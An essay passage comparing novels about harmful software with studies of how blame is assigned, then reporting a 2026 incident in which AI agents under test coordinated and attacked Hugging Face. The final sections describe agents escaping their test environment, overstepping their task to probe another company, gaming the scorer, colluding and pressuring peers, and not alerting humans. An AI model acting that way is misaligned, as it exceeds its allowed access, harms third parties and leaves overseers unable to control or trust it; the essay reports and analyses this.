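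In The Fear Index, Hoffmann never wanted a crash, so VIXAL's trades don't depend on his wanting one. He didn't order the persecution either, but there the program itself seems to have a goal. If VIXAL had no use for his fear, it would go on trading, but the Darwin book would never arrive.

ATHENA's researchers only wanted to reduce spam, but spammers die as a result. In *Maelstrom*, whoever wrote 94's ancestor must have had a purpose for it, but the code lost that purpose long ago, and the legend of Lenie Clarke spreads without it. The authorities deliberately burn the places she has visited, and they would stop if they changed their minds.

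This test shows whether finding and stopping someone who meant harm would have helped, not whether anybody is responsible. Hoffmann passes it easily, yet VIXAL would have made no trades if he had never switched it on.

### Programs that want nothing

There is a good case that these novels have escaped villain framing, because their programs have no desires. Viewers learn from HAL to watch for signs of a mind, such as an evasive answer or a plea for mercy, and will therefore feel safe with a spam filter. Readers of *Daemon* learn that a script that only matches keywords can get a man killed, which is worth knowing even if no one like Sobol is behind it. A manager who has read the book might check which of the programs that run overnight at her company can issue a payment or unlock a door, without wondering whether any of them is conscious.

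The characters in *Daemon* are alerted by Sobol's booby traps, recordings and money, but a manager whose programmers all mean well will find no such warning signs. Readers also tend to remember these programs as having minds, even when the novelist gave them none. Time's interviewer called the Daemon superbrilliant, one reviewer said it had a conscience, and the scholars Nitzan and Bichler described VIXAL as self-aware.

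### Villains who have moved

A less generous view is that the novels only move the villain from the machine to its maker or an institution. Benford, Brunner and Suarez all began with problems nobody had intended and then added culprits.

An institution may be the more misleading culprit, because blaming it seems to explain how a whole society went wrong while still giving readers somebody to hate. The Shockwave Rider treats most of the problem as solved once Haflinger has exposed the officials, but a new government would inherit a net that cuts off a man's electricity because of an anonymous accusation. A wicked programmer is also easier to believe in than HAL, so readers may be quicker to look for one after a real crash, and some of the press cast Sarao in that role.

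This describes Brunner and Suarez well, but it doesn't fit the other three novels. Nobody wanted VIXAL's bet on a crash, ATHENA's killings or Clarke's legend. It is also a little unfair to say that Brunner and Suarez "only" moved the villain. A human villain can be prosecuted or voted out, so readers have more ways to respond than unplugging a computer. And some people do use software to cheat. Sarao meant to deceive other traders, even if he never meant to cause a crash, and a public that had learned never to suspect anyone would have left him alone.

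### Makers who should answer

Others would say that such stories should include the software's author, because real software has makers who should answer for what it does. Somebody chooses the objective, decides how much testing is enough, and sells the product. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases such as "the AI decided" can shift responsibility away from the organisations that design and run a system. In the extreme, a company could escape blame by pointing to its AI agent. On this view, Sobol's recordings are useful because they remind readers that a person wrote the Daemon, and *Maelstrom* would be the misleading book because it makes code look like a natural force.

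The view seems right about responsibility, but Sobol is a poor example of it. He is responsible for the killings because he planned them, so a reader who takes him as the model might excuse any maker who can show that he didn't plan the harm. That was roughly Morris's defence, and the judges rejected it. Hoffmann is a better model because readers can hold him responsible without believing that he intended what happened. He wanted neither the crash nor the persecution, but he had seen at CERN how such a program could get out of control.

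### Does a plot need someone who means harm?

Some writers might reply that a plot needs someone who means harm, and several wrote as though it did. Benford added his swindlers because a nuisance in the code wasn't enough for a story, Suarez cut the scenes in which the Daemon failed, and Harris needed a threat downstairs at four in the morning.

*Maelstrom* and *Rule 34* suggest that the rule is too strict. Both have plots, though nobody in either book planned what the software does. Clarke wants revenge, Kavanaugh wants to solve her case, and the software gets in their way as a storm would in a story about sailors. So a plot seems to need a person with a purpose and an obstacle to it, but the obstacle needn't have a purpose of its own.

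A culprit is most useful at the end of a novel, when the police can arrest him and he can explain himself. Readers complained about the endings of *Daemon* and *The Fear Index*, but the lack of a culprit to arrest may not be the reason, since *Black Gate* also complained about the ending of Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*, in which the culprits are a government.

The crashed Altos and the Morris worm would both make good stories, since each accident happened over a night or so and involved a few people who knew what was at stake.

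The Flash Crash is much harder to turn into a story. It involved thousands of traders who had never met, most of them acting reasonably, and it was over before many of them knew what had happened. Novelists can handle an accident, but a diffuse failure gives them nobody to follow, so it may be the kind of harm readers have the fewest stories about.

### How a word moves the blame

Experiments can test whether the wording of a story changes whom people blame. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500. The Paris collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it, apparently using code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Christie's announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind", and Obvious received all the money.

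In the first experiment, people read how software and people produce such a picture, then rated how responsible each contributor was. Some read that the picture had sold at a prestigious auction house, and others that it had violated copyright law and led to a fine. People who saw the software as more humanlike than the median participant did gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the rest. The link was stronger when the outcome was bad.

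The second experiment described the software to some people as a tool in an artist's hands and to others as an AI artist acting independently. People who read about the AI artist gave more responsibility to the software and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who had used the software. When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines, the artist's share also fell and the technologist's rose.

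Humanlike language moved responsibility from the person who used the software to the person who built it, rather than reducing everyone's responsibility, as critics had suggested it might. If that holds for trading programs, a reader who thinks of VIXAL as another HAL will blame Hoffmann more and Quarry less, although it was Quarry who brushed aside the risk officer.

That condition is far from certain, because the participants were judging a picture and a fine, and nobody was hurt. They were also online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who may not resemble the wider public. The second version gave the software both independent actions and humanlike language, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Epstein and colleagues also cite a study by Gill that is closer to the novels' subject. Its participants thought harming a pedestrian was more permissible for a self-driving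 car than for a human driver, and the difference came from the responsibility they assigned to the car.

Some of this shift may have nothing to do with machines. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues, in which people gave a creator less credit and responsibility the more help he had. The effect did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. Sobol is an exception. He had a company to help him and still gets nearly all the blame, presumably because he alone knew the plan.

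Blame also seems harder to shift than credit. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. They judged someone who had produced something useful or harmful with an ordinary language model, one trained on that person's own earlier work, or no AI. Users of the personalised model generally got more credit for a good result than users of the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to the blame for a harmful result, with a partial exception in China.

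People can also blame someone who had little control over a harm just because they were closest to it. Epstein and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term for this, a "moral crumple zone", and give the example of a passenger who shouts at an airline employee about a cancelled flight. Kate is in a similar position in *The Shockwave Rider* when Haflinger hits her for following Hearing Aid's call policy.

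These experiments show that a few sentences can change, within minutes, how people assign responsibility. None of them tested novels, and a thriller that someone read ten years ago may have no such effect.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, analysts of AI risk mostly sorted harms into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where the system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also considering structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push people towards risky choices.

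One of their examples is the First World War. According to a well-known but disputed interpretation, Europe's railway timetables helped cause it because interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them.

The other main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The pressure on the engineers was part of the cause of what looked like an accident.

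Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether changing one person's behaviour would make much difference. They compare structural harms to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. The removal test separates misuse from other harms by taking away the intention, and their question then separates accidents from structural harms.

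| Case | Does the harm survive if nobody wants it? | Could one person or firm have prevented it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daemon's killings | No | Yes | Misuse |
| Haflinger's last worm | No | Yes | Deliberate, and misuse only if he was wrong to do it |
| The Xerox worm | Yes | Yes | Accident |
| The Morris worm's crashes | Yes | Yes | Accident, after a deliberate trespass |
| ATHENA's killings | Yes | Yes | Accident |
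| VIXAL's trades | Yes | For the fund, yes; for the whole market, doubtful | Accident and structure |
| The Flash Crash | Yes | Doubtful | Structure, with some misuse by Sarao |
| Lenie Clarke's legend | Yes | No | Structure |

The Flash Crash is the hardest case to classify. If the fund company had sold more slowly, the market might well have avoided a crash that afternoon. But with buyers so scarce, another large sale could have set off a similar fall the following week.

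The labels also affect who gets blamed. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "accident" can imply fault when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter places negligence between accident and misuse, and Hoffmann fits that category.

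Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, took the structural idea much further. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. If AI systems come to do most of the work, that dependence could weaken in four steps:

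1. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't.
2. Less money goes to workers, who then have less to spend and less to gain by going on strike.
3. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to voters.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which speeds up the first step.

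This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people keep their wealth but lose their influence over what the economy does. Harris came close to this idea in The Fear Index with the slogan about a company with no workers and no managers. When the slogan appears, Quarry is in a similar situation, richer than ever while VIXAL runs the fund.

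*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument does depend heavily on that assumption, because if machines took over half of all jobs and then stopped improving, the people in the other half could still strike, spend and vote with some effect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test, and each was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the records at OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*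 (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were mostly looking for information about the program that would score their work. METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model judged the main motive to be learning about the scorer for around 60 per cent of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. METR does not list a wish to hurt Hugging Face among the motives. It did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

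The attack may also have been pointless. The agents could already produce the answers the test asked for, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*). The state also says that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from their test environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other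 incidents*). It wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. It also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California calls the attack predictable, but it also says that the models "do not behave predictably". Both can be true, just as a farmer who leaves a gate open can expect a cow to wander onto the road without knowing which one. The state reportedly accuses OpenAI of recklessness and of misleading the public, but not of wanting the attack. Like the judges in the Morris case, it is trying to hold the accused responsible for more than they intended.

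OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is close to a structural defence, since changing one lab might not fix a problem they all share. But Uber's engineers also faced pressure from competitors, and they still turned off the brake. The court has not yet decided how far California is right.

Bonta has anticipated another defence, telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). News reports sometimes make the machine sound responsible, as when Boone writes that OpenAI's system hacked into another company "on its own". In the art experiment, language like that moved responsibility from the software's user to its maker. Here it would make little difference, because OpenAI both built the agents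 and ran the test.

### Which novel comes closest

*Daemon* is the nearest match on the surface, but the real case has no counterpart to Sobol. In both, strangers join a hidden network, take assignments through it and help to attack a company. METR found a leading coordinator, an agent that sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. However, it had much the same goal as the others, a passing score on an impossible task. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, which could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting it.

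*Rule 34* fits the agents' conduct better. ATHENA's objective counted spam but left out the lives of spammers. The agents were pursuing a score and treated another company's computers as a place to look for clues. If California is right about the early warnings, *The Fear Index* is the best match for the company's part, because Hoffmann also had a warning and went ahead.

The agents did more for one another than the software does in any of the five stories. Some agents ran risky experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the results, in several cases under pressure from other agents.

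"Mindless" describes these systems badly, because some of the agents showed understanding. Some worked out that their tasks were impossible. They read a research paper to find out how the test might mark them, and reached a wrong but reasonable conclusion. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, on the grounds that this would be manipulating a real person. METR's account doesn't settle whether the agents are conscious. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others, but, like the slogan in *The Fear Index*, the words don't prove any feeling.

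A program with that much understanding can also recognise that it is doing something wrong, which a worm or a spam filter can't. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It sounds more like a clerk following colleagues into fraud than like HAL. METR found only a few agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. One agent, however, called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.
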